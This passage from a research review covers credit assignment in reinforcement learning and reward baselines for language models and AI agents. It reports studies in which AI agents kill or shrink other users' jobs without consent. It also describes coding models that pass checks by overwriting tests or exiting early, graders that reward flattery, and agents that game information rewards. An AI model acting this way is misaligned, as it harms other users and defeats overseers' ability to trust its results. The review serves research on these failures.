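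In the fourth setting, agents arranged a shared meal or trip in which one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. When researchers shared a budget, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. In the group bookings, someone almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often had not received the message when it paid.

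In 72% of the group bookings with Opus 5, at least one agent made a change that went against another user's request. A reward based on each agent's effect on its own user would not include that harm. But Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that such changes caused the teams' worse results, or measure how many users each action affected. Because they designed the scenarios so that not everyone could get what they wanted, the results also do not show how common these problems are in ordinary use.

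Separate agents do not always do worse than a coordinator. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the teams' success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. For group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a check that stopped an agent from paying until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these attempts then succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the check. The size of a spillover therefore depends on the instructions and software around a model as well as on the model itself, and a test may no longer apply once any of these changes.

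### Spillovers from AI assistants at work

Field evidence suggests a similar problem in software development, where AI helps people write code faster and others then have to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company whose chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of code changes merged per engineer. The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

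The number of changes proposed at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The target measure included the extra output but not the heavier reviewer load or the decline in human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though He and colleagues caution that the reversal rate misses many kinds of defect.

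Spillovers may also have distorted the estimate of 1.5. Developers chose when to start using AI, and He and colleagues compared them with coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. If those coworkers wrote less code because they had more to review, the comparison would overstate the gain.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift in Microsoft's open-source projects after the release of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The study compared projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more changes. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own coding activity fell by 19%. Core developers could also use Copilot, so the 19% drop combines the effect of their own use with the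 effect of other people's use.

### Evidence that effects can stay local

Other studies looked for spillovers and found little or none. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for the next person to work on. In an experiment with 151 participants, mostly professional developers, some added a feature to a program with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended the resulting code without AI. The second group's speed and code quality did not differ significantly between code written with AI and code written without it. The experiment took place in 2024, before coding agents became common, and tested a single handover, not the volume of code that overloaded reviewers in the company study.

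*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, but their time in meetings, which workers can only change by coordinating with each other, stayed about the same. The results were similar for workers with more close colleagues who also had Copilot. However, the median worker had only one such colleague, so the trial provides little evidence about offices where everyone uses it.

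*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a hospital trial in China that tested for spillovers more directly, over more than 10,000 visits. The researchers randomly divided doctors into two groups. In one group, a random half of each doctor's patients got access to an AI chatbot before their appointment. In the other group, no patients did.

| Comparison | What it measures |
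|---|---|
| Patients with and without access who see the same doctors | The effect of access |
| Patients without access, between the two groups of doctors | The spillover through doctors |

Access reduced the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Patients without access got similar treatment in both groups, so there was no sign that doctors changed how they treated them. But only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so roughly one in twelve patients of the doctors in the first group used it. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to that level of exposure.

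A precise estimate near zero is more useful than a failure to find an effect. In *Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation* (Goette and Lim, 2025), feedback on showers reduced shower use among over 2,000 residents but had almost no effect on their use of air conditioning, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large one. By contrast, *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) reports that AI still appeared to raise authors' output after excluding comparison authors with links to AI users. This suggests that spillovers did not produce the result, but it does not limit how large they could have been.

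### How a team could show that effects are local

A team that wants to treat an update's effects as local could adapt the hospital's design by giving the update to nobody in some workplaces, a tenth of the staff in others, and half or nearly all in the rest. If people without the update do equally well at every level of exposure, spillovers are probably small. Comparing whole workplaces that have the update with whole workplaces that don't then audits the total effect, including spillovers among people who all have the update.

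The team should decide in advance how large a spillover it will accept. Suppose half of the 50 people in a workplace get an update that improves each one's outcome by 0.5, for a direct gain of 12.5. If spillovers lower all 50 people's outcomes by 0.05 each, the loss is 2.5, or a fifth of the gain. The team might accept a loss of that size and aim to measure the spillover per person to within 0.05. With a standard deviation of 1 and independent outcomes, it needs about 3,100 people without the update in the half-treated workplaces and as many in untreated ones. If colleagues' outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 and the team observes 25 people per workplace, it needs about 10,400 people in each group, from roughly 420 workplaces.

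The result also depends on whom the team counts as neighbours. *A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* (2026) revisits a study of French economists that found no effect of colleagues' publications when everyone at the university counted as a colleague. When only people in the same field counted, one more publication by colleagues was associated with about 0.6 more publications by the economist. Similarly, an AI assistant's effect on two code reviewers could disappear in an average over 500 employees.

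The choice of test matters if spillovers help some people and harm others. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) compared several tests in simulations. They were about equally good at detecting a constant spillover, but when its size and direction varied with people's characteristics, one based on machine learning detected it far more often than the rest.

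The bandit's assumption can be useful even when an action's effects spread from one person to another. If effects spread within a workplace but not beyond it, the team can treat each workplace's total as one variable. An action that reaches three of 400 workplaces then has L = 3. An update released to all of them at once still has L = 400, so this grouping helps only while the team can choose which workplaces get the update.

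## Giving credit in long sequences of actions

An action in a game of chess or a course of treatment can change the choices that come later, which doesn't happen in a bandit. Success may also come long after the actions that caused it. Working out which actions in a long sequence led to a good result is called the credit assignment problem.

### Return, value and advantage

At each step t, a policy observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. The action may change the next state. The return is the total reward of one run,

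G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Three averages describe what to expect:

- The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy carries on as usual.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the policy takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual.
- The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

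Suppose a player first chooses between a quiz and a coin toss. In the quiz, one of two answers is right and earns 1 point. The coin toss earns 1 point half the time, and after it the player presses one of two buttons, neither of which has any effect. With γ = 1, a policy that makes every choice at random has a value of 0.5 at the start. Choosing the quiz has an advantage of 0, because a random answer also earns 0.5 on average. The right answer has an advantage of 0.5, the wrong answer −0.5, and each button 0.

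If the policy learns to answer correctly 90% of the time, the quiz has a value of 0.9 and the value at the start rises to 0.7. Choosing the quiz now has an advantage of 0.2, while the right answer has an advantage of only 0.1. Because the baseline changes with the policy, the average advantage is zero for every policy, so this average cannot measure progress. But the advantage counts all of an action's later consequences, so it avoids the flaw that made the stepwise reward favour patching a machine over repairing it.

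### Why subtracting the value is safe

Policy-gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. After each action, they multiply the return that followed by ∇log π(a | s), the direction that makes the action more likely. Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Subtracting any baseline b(s) from the return leaves the average update unchanged, because

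E[b(s)∇log π(a | s)] = b(s) Σₐ π(a | s)∇log π(a | s) = b(s)∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s)∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever the baseline adds to one action's probability it takes away from the others.

In the quiz, let the only parameter be the probability of giving the right answer, currently 0.5. The multiplier ∇log π is then 2 after a right answer and −2 after a wrong one.

| Baseline subtracted | Update after a right answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average |
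|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 (the value) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | −198 | 200 | 1 |

All three baselines give the same average update, but subtracting the value removes the noise, while subtracting 100 adds a lot of it. The baseline can depend on the state but not on the action. If the designer subtracted 1 after right answers and 0 after wrong ones, every update would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

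### The advantage as a causal effect

Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, define the causal effect of action a on a quantity X in state s as

E[X | s, a] − E[X | s].

With more than two actions, there is no obvious alternative to compare each action with, so the baseline is what would normally happen under the policy. If the outcome being measured is the return, an action's effect relative to this baseline is exactly its advantage.

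The definition uses ordinary averages, so it gives a causal effect only if nothing hidden influences both the action and the return. Pan and colleagues therefore restrict it to settings where the policy observes the full state. If a policy chooses actions using only the recorded state, its own actions have no such hidden influence. Data from an earlier system may have one. In the example of the system that showed larger contests mainly to heavy users, heavy use is a hidden influence if the records do not show who those users are.

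An effect defined this way can be easier to learn than an action value. Pan and colleagues use a chain of states in which going up earns 1, going down earns 0, and both lead to the same next state. With 128 states and a policy that chooses at random, going up in the first state has an action value of 64.5 and going down has 63.5. If the policy later learns to go up everywhere else, these values become 128 and 127. The advantages stay at 0.5 and −0.5 because the expected later rewards are the same for both actions and cancel.

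In general, the advantage depends on the policy's later behaviour only until the action stops affecting future rewards. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, Pan and colleagues found that advantages changed less during training than action values did. They don't expect this stability where early actions lead to completely different branches.

### Learning the advantage directly

The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, first learns the value function and then estimates advantages from it. Direct Advantage Estimation (DAE) instead looks for the function Â that best accounts for the returns of whole runs. It minimises

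E[(G − Σₜ γᵗÂ(sₜ, aₜ))²]

subject to the centring constraint

Σₐ π(a | s)Â(s, a) = 0 in every state s.

Without the constraint, Â could simply equal the reward at each step and the error would be zero. With it, Pan and colleagues prove that the best Â is the true advantage for every state and action the policy can reach. A neural network can satisfy the constraint automatically if the designer subtracts the policy's average from its output:

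Â(s, a) = f(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s)f(s, b).

Carranza and colleagues centre their effect model for bandits in the same way. The sum over actions is easy to compute when there are only a few actions, but hard when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, so Pan and colleagues tested only discrete actions.

They used both methods to train policies with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. On 49 Atari games, DAE's average score during training was higher on 32, lower on 10 and similar on 7. With a deeper network, the counts were 35, 6 and 8. DAE also did better on all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In the 128-state chain, DAE was slower at first because its early estimates were badly biased, but it later overtook the usual method.

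### Splitting a return into skill and luck

In the original method, chance events stay in the error that DAE minimises. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separate them by treating chance as a second player, "nature", who chooses the next state. Nature's advantage is the value of the state that actually came next minus the average value of the states that could have come next:

B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′) | sₜ, aₜ].

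The return of any run then splits exactly into an average, a part due to the policy's actions and a part due to chance:

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ[A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

For the policy that plays the quiz-or-coin game at random, the split is as follows.

| Run | Return | Average | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, right answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quiz, wrong answer | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
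| Coin, win | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin, loss | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The split holds for every run, whichever policy produced it, so a learner can use it to evaluate one policy from another policy's old data without the old policy's action probabilities. The old data must still cover the situations that the new policy would reach. The learner also needs a model of how likely each next state is, because the luck term must average zero too. In MinAtar, including the luck term clearly helped in games with chance events and made no difference in the others.

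In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) extend the method to settings where the policy sees only part of the state. They replace the state with the whole history of observations, actions and rewards, and predict a compressed summary of the next observation instead of the full image. On 47 Atari games, the new version matched Rainbow, a well-known method, using 20 million frames of play where Rainbow used 200 million. Part of that gain came from a larger network. When Rainbow also had a larger network, DAE needed one several times wider to match it, but still used only a tenth of the data.

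They then removed one component at a time and measured performance by averaging the middle half of the scores across games.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 2.79 |
| Recent frames instead of the whole history | 2.33 |
| No luck term | 1.75 |
| Learning from one step at a time instead of 16 | 1.05 |

Separating out luck therefore mattered, but learning from longer stretches of play mattered more.

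### Replaying a run with different actions

An advantage is an average over many runs, so it gives the random policy no credit for choosing the quiz, even in a run where the policy went on to answer correctly. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, instead ask what each action contributed to the outcome of the run that actually happened. Their method replays that run in a simulator.

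1. It picks a set Z of actions to replace and starts from the recorded first state.
2. For an action in Z, it draws a substitute from a baseline policy. For any other action, it repeats the recorded one if the replay is still in the recorded state, and otherwise lets the current policy choose.
3. If the state and action both match the record, it reuses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise, the simulator draws new ones.
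4. It subtracts the replay's return from the recorded return. The average of this difference is f(Z), the joint contribution of the actions in Z.

The method then divides the total among the T actions with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings. The credit for action t is

φₜ = Σ_Z [|Z|!(T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] · [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)],

where the sum covers every set Z that leaves out action t. This is the average amount that replacing action t adds to f if the method replaces the actions one by one in random order.

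The quiz-or-coin game is a short version of an example that Li and colleagues use to compare methods. Suppose the random policy chose the quiz and answered correctly, and the same policy is the baseline. If the method replaces only the first choice, half the replays choose the quiz again and keep the right answer, while the others toss a coin. The average return is 0.75, so f is 0.25. Replacing only the answer, or both choices, lowers the average return to 0.5, so f is 0.5. The first choice therefore adds 0.25 when replaced first and nothing when replaced second, so its credit is the average, 0.125. The answer adds 0.5 when replaced first and 0.25 when replaced second, so its credit is 0.375.

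| Run | Credit for the first choice | Credit for the answer or button |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz, right answer | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Quiz, wrong answer | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Coin, win | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin, loss | −0.25 | 0 |

Pressing the useless button earns no credit, and choosing the quiz earns some when a right answer follows. Li and colleagues report that none of the earlier methods they tested gets both right. However, choosing the quiz earns more credit than choosing the coin only when credit is averaged over the coin's outcomes. In a single winning run, choosing the coin earns 0.25, twice as much as choosing the quiz.

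With 100 actions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, so the method samples a few and corrects for how it picked them. It samples very small and very large sets more often, since they have the most weight in the formula.

The credits also depend on the baseline policy. Li and colleagues show this in a small maze where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the baseline acts randomly, all the steps get similar credit, because a single mistake would usually ruin the run. When the baseline heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door opens get almost no credit, because the baseline already moves correctly there. The credit goes in equal shares to fetching the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would not have made.

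### Does the best policy stay the best?

The cancellation argument for single choices also applies to whole runs. The Shapley credits in a run add up to the recorded return minus the return of a replay with every action replaced. If the baseline policy is fixed, the expected return of that replay doesn't depend on the learning policy. Expected total credit then differs from expected return by a constant, so the same policy maximises both.

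However, Li and colleagues use the current policy as its own baseline in their training experiments. The expected total credit is then zero for every policy, so it cannot be used to identify the best one. The argument still holds for a single update if the designer treats the baseline as fixed during that update.

The proof has another gap. It shows that the average policy-gradient update is correct if every action's update uses the run's total credit, but the algorithm updates each action using only that action's credit and the credit of later actions. In the quiz-or-coin game, the correct average update for the probability of a right answer is 0.5, because the policy reaches the quiz half the time. The answer's own credit gives 0.375. The missing 0.125 is in the credit for the first choice, which also depends on whether the answer was right. In this game the update has the right sign and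 is a quarter too small, so the best policy may well stay the same in practice, but the proof does not establish this.

### Which chance events stay fixed?

The replay rule assumes that chance events following different actions, or the same action in different states, are independent. Suppose the coin toss comes after the button press, as in the original example by Li and colleagues. Pressing the other button then makes the simulator toss a new coin. The chosen button gets a credit of 0.1875 after a win and −0.1875 after a loss, so its credit is zero only on average.

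Li and colleagues point out that any problem of this kind can be described with independent chance events without changing which policy is best, but the description affects the credit for a particular run. In one of their examples, the return is 100 points if a coin lands heads, plus 1 point for the right action. They give the action a credit of exactly 1 with no noise, which requires the coin to land the same way under both actions. Their replay rule would toss the coin again, so a single comparison could be wrong by 100 points. The designer could prevent this by recording the toss as part of the state, if it happens before the action and does not depend on it.

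Bareinboim and colleagues would class what a different action would have led to in one particular run as a question about "imagining", so in general more experiments would not settle which description is right.

### Benchmark results

The Shapley method had its largest advantage in the noisiest test, a 100-step task in which only the first action affects the final reward and every reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 runs, the Shapley method always learned the right action, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, succeeded in about 58% of runs and PPO in about 5%. The Shapley method needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but each episode included a replay, so it used about half as many simulated steps as PPO.

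In a 100-step version of the skill-or-luck problem, several older methods did as well as the Shapley method or better when rewards had no added noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, the Shapley method did better than all of them. Replaying a run cancels the noise from steps that stay the same, so it helps little when there is no noise.

Another task was a chain of up to 25 steps in which every action had to be correct and a tempting shortcut gave about half the reward. Every run started with one recorded success. The older methods had failed by the time chains reached 15 steps, while the Shapley method kept learning, though less reliably on the longest chains. It failed without a scheme that replays high-credit parts of old runs more often. With 16 replays per episode, each episode took 17 times as many simulated steps, so the method needed fewer episodes but not less total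 simulation.

### What deployed systems often lack

Li and colleagues state that their method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. This is not always possible outside a simulator. For example, a shop cannot rerun last week with a different email. A coding agent that works on a copy of a program can restore the copy, but it cannot unsend a message to a colleague. A language model can at least answer the same prompt several times, so the average reward of those answers can serve as a baseline.

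If the designer replaces real people with a model of them, the credits reflect how the model behaves, including its errors. For example, if simulated customers respond to a discount differently than real customers would, the credit for offering it will be wrong. Li and colleagues ran all their tests in small artificial worlds whose exact rules were built into the simulator, and they leave Atari games to future work.

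DAE does not need to rewind anything, so it is easier to use on records from a deployed system. But it still needs a great deal of experience. Twenty million frames are easy to collect in a video game, while a shop that makes one decision a week records only about 500 decisions in ten years. Using the whole history instead of the state helps only if the history contains everything that influenced the recorded actions.

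### Do few affected variables still reduce regret?

The L² guarantee of Hsieh and colleagues does not directly apply to sequences of actions, because an action's effects can spread to more variables over time. An action that affects two variables at first can affect all 100 within six steps if each affected variable changes one new variable at every step.

A designer could treat a whole run as one action if each run starts afresh. L would then count every variable affected at any point in the run. But with ten actions and five steps there are 100,000 possible plans, and the regret bound grows in proportion to that number.

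The closest results for sequences come from dividing the state into a part the policy can influence and a part it cannot. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, give the example of a reservoir. The operator controls how much water to release, which changes the water level but not the rainfall. They assume that the learner knows exactly how its actions change the controllable part and only has to learn how the rest behaves. It can learn this without exploring, because its actions don't affect the rainfall.

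Let the uncontrollable part have U possible states and the controllable part C. With A actions and K episodes of H steps each, the main terms of the regret bounds, ignoring logarithms, are:

| Algorithm | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| A standard algorithm that ignores the division | H²√(UCAK) |
| The algorithm of Maran and colleagues | H²√(UK) |

With 10 levels of inflow, 20 water levels and 5 possible releases, the second bound is a tenth of the first. Maran and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on U. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even with a single step, regret is at least of order √(rK) if the uncontrollable part has 2r states. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) likewise bounds regret by counting how often the learner visits each uncontrollable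 state.

These bounds grow with the size of the part of the world that actions do not affect. If 90 of 100 yes-or-no variables are outside the policy's control, U can be as large as 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, and the bound is useless without further assumptions. The bound for the uplifting bandit grows instead with the part that actions affect, and a learner that knows which variables each action affects can leave the same 90 out of its estimates. In a sequence of actions, the learner may need to predict them, because the best amount of water to release today depends on whether it will rain tomorrow.

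## Rewarding language models relative to a baseline

Some baselines are much easier to obtain for a language model than for a policy used in a shop or hospital, because a developer can repeat a prompt or restart an answer from the middle.

| Baseline | What the reward measures | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The average score of several answers to the same prompt | How much higher the grader scores this answer | Exploit the grader's mistakes |
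| The chance of a correct final answer before a step | How much the step changed that chance | Take steps that raise the estimate without helping to finish the task |
| An earlier attempt, or a student's score before a lesson | The improvement | Make the earlier attempt weak, or give the student the answer |

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The *DeepSeekMath* paper (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has become a standard way to train language models. The model writes several answers to a prompt and a grader scores each one. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the advantage of answer i, with score rᵢ, as

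Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score in the group) / standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If two are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it.

| Correct answers out of eight | Correct answer, before scaling | Correct answer, after scaling | Wrong answer, before scaling | Wrong answer, after scaling |
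|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | +1.73 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. This is common when problems are hard. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in about 66% of groups. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often all five attempts at a prompt got the same score early in training. This happened in 31% to 42% of groups on two benchmarks, and in 76% to 81% on a third with much longer tasks.

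GRPO includes each answer's reward in its own baseline. The leave-one-out method instead subtracts the average reward of the other answers. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses this method as its standard. With two correct answers out of eight, the method gives advantages of +0.86 for correct answers and −0.29 for incorrect ones. These are the unscaled GRPO advantages multiplied by 8/7, so the direction of the update is the same.

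Neither baseline helps with bad answers that the model rarely produces. A harmful reply that appears once in a million answers will almost never be among the eight, so training rarely reduces its probability directly. In a small test by Zhao and colleagues, standard methods soon stopped reducing the probability of offensive completions by much. A method that searched for such completions kept reducing their probability, with almost the same average reward.

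### What the group average leaves unchanged

Subtracting the group average reduces noise from differences between prompts, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. But the reward is still the grader's score, not the reply's effect on the user. If the grader gives flattering replies higher scores, GRPO will train the model to flatter, and subtracting what would have happened without any reply wouldn't change that. To reward an effect on the user, the developer would have to measure something that happens to the user after the reply.

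Even automatic answer checkers make mistakes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) notes that maths graders usually ignore the intermediate steps and that unit tests, which check whether code works, are always incomplete. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists ways trained coding models have passed without solving the task, such as overwriting the tests or ending the program early. If one of eight answers passes by cheating and the seven honest attempts fail, GRPO gives the cheating answer an advantage of +2.65.

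Accurate scores can also slow learning. Shang and colleagues show that rewarding partly correct answers can hurt if the language model produces them much more often than fully correct ones. In the simplest version of their theoretical model, an answer's own push on its probability equals that probability times the answer's advantage. Suppose the language model gives a fully correct answer 1% of the time, a partly correct one 50% of the time and a wrong one otherwise.

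| Score for a partly correct answer | Push towards fully correct answers | Push towards partly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.010 | −0.005 |

With partial credit, the model moves about 16 times faster towards partly correct answers than towards fully correct ones. Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall for an arbitrarily long time. Giving partly correct answers no credit can therefore speed up learning, even though it makes the scores less accurate.

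### Rewarding each step for its progress

GRPO gives every step in an answer the same credit. If a wrong solution begins with several good steps, training makes those steps less likely too. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, instead rewarded each step of a mathematical solution for changing the chance of a correct final answer:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

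To estimate these chances, a developer can have a model finish the solution several times from each point and count the correct answers. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed before a step and 5 of 8 succeed after it, the estimated progress is 0.375. But the standard error is 0.23, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 170 attempts from each point. Setlur and colleagues used attempts like these to train a separate model that predicts the chance of success, so they didn't have to repeat the sampling for every new step.

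The prover is the model that finishes the solutions. If the prover is the model being trained, progress is that model's advantage. Policy-gradient training already uses the advantage, so adding it again provides no new information. A very weak prover fails from almost every point, and a very strong one succeeds from almost every point, so neither helps distinguish good steps from bad ones.

For example, suppose a step raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 10% to 20%. A prover that makes K attempts, and succeeds if any of them is correct, has a success rate of 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

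| Attempts | Success rate before the step | Success rate after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 0.25 |
| 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 0.03 |

When Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a small model's search for solutions, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32.

They also tested progress as a reward during training, using Google's Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on competition maths problems. Adding progress to the reward for the final answer raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as with the final-answer reward alone. The smaller model was the better prover for training both models, so a prover does not have to be stronger than the model it helps to train.

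Rewarding each step by the prover's chance of success after it, instead of by the change in that chance, failed badly with strong provers. The trained models only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve a problem after a useless step, so each rephrasing earned a high reward. A progress reward, which measures the change, would have been about zero.

The progress of all the steps in a solution adds up to the solution's final score minus the prover's chance of success at the start, and the model in training cannot change that starting chance. But the training update credits each step with only its own progress under the prover, so a step can earn credit for setting up a method that the prover can finish but the model in training cannot. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend a prover that distinguishes between steps well without disagreeing too much with the model about which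 steps are good.

### Rewarding useful searches

Many language models now work as agents that take several turns, such as searching the web before answering. Wang, Dai and colleagues reward each search by how much it raises the probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer. If that probability is 0.05 before a search and 0.30 after it, the search earns 0.25. Calculating the probability takes one pass through the model, which uses much less compute than finishing the task many times to measure the success rate. The two measures differ, because a model can assign a higher probability to the correct answer and still give a wrong one.

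They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward together with a reward for the final answer. Across seven sets of questions, its average score for matching the words of the correct answer was 58.7 out of 100, compared with 51.9 for GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 47.6 and 32.3. Smaller models benefit more because they more often get a hard question wrong on every attempt, which gives GRPO no training signal.

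*A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no advantage from running the same method with other models, a local search engine and a stricter measure. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average share of exactly correct answers on questions that require several facts.

| Training method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0% |
| Reward for each search, all turns compared together | 44.9% |
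| Reward for each search, turns compared only at the same position | 46.3% |
| Full A²TGPO method | 48.1% |

The A²TGPO paper traces much of the problem to the baseline. The original method subtracts a single average from the rewards of all turns, but the first search usually provides the most information. Suppose first searches typically raise the probability by 0.30 and second searches by 0.05. A poor first search that adds 0.20 then looks better than a good second search that adds 0.10. A²TGPO compares each search only with other searches from the same turn.

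Using a single average as the baseline also penalizes every turn. If the average is 0.15, another search that raises the probability of the correct answer by 0.10 lowers the total credit by 0.05. Subtracting a constant is harmless when the number of turns is fixed, but here the model decides when to stop.

A search can also earn credit without leading to a usable answer. *CIGPO* (2026) totaled the information rewards in each of 3,972 runs of a similar method. The totals averaged 4.06 for runs with correct answers, 2.97 for those with badly formatted answers and 2.10 for those with wrong answers. The reward is therefore somewhat related to success, although easier questions may explain part of the difference. An agent could perhaps also raise its reward by listing many possible answers, since mentioning the correct one may make it more probable. Developers still need to reward the final answer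 for these reasons.

### Rewarding useful questions

Methods that track the probability of the correct answer work only if the developer knows that answer. When a user asks an assistant to book a flight, there may be no correct answer until the user has named a date and a budget. Kong and colleagues therefore reward an assistant's question for how much the reply changes what the assistant does next. They compute the log probability of the assistant's actual next action twice, once with the reply and once with the text "No information found" in its place. The reward is the difference between the two, averaged over the action's tokens (words or parts of words).

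The baseline is the same conversation without the information. The reward measures only whether the reply changed the next action, so a misleading reply could earn as much as a helpful one. Kong and colleagues therefore add this reward to one for completing the task, and give the first less weight when performance varies more across the attempts in a group.

| Version | Average score, 7-billion-parameter model | Average score, 4-billion-parameter model |
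|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best other training method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Information reward only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Information and task rewards | 0.455 | 0.481 |

After training with only the information reward, the smaller model did slightly worse than before. Adding the task reward gave the best average scores for both models. The scores come from benchmarks in travel planning, programming and customer service, mostly with language models playing the users.

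An assistant might earn this reward by asking vague questions that draw long replies. Kong and colleagues found that, among the 10% of turns with the highest information rewards, 58.8% were specific questions about the task and 12.4% were general open questions. When they stopped adjusting the weight of the information reward, general questions became much more frequent and conversations grew longer. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) instead limits the problem by capping the information reward for each question and penalizing longer conversations.

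### Sharing credit among several agents

Difference rewards can also train teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rewards an agent for the difference between the team's score with and without its contribution. This comparison cannot be made for the agent that writes the final answer, because removing its contribution would leave nothing to score.

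In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose replacing a single message instead. Their method, C3, returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, has the agent write alternatives, and lets the rest of the team continue from each one. Suppose one agent plans a solution and another carries it out. If one plan leads to a correct answer in three of four attempts and an alternative does so in one of four, the first plan's credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and the alternative's is −0.5.

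Removing an agent also changes what later agents read, perhaps to something they would never normally see. Chen, Sun and colleagues show that this adds the same error to the credit of every message the agent might have written at that point. The error doesn't affect which message ranks highest, but it can distort comparisons between agents. C3 avoids this error because every alternative is a message the agent could have written. Its estimates are correct on average if the record contains everything that affects later agents, including any tool results.

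Chen, Sun and colleagues checked the estimates by ranking alternative messages using four continuations each, then comparing the ranking with one based on 16 new continuations. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate 16-continuation rankings. A model trained to predict each message's value reached only 0.29.

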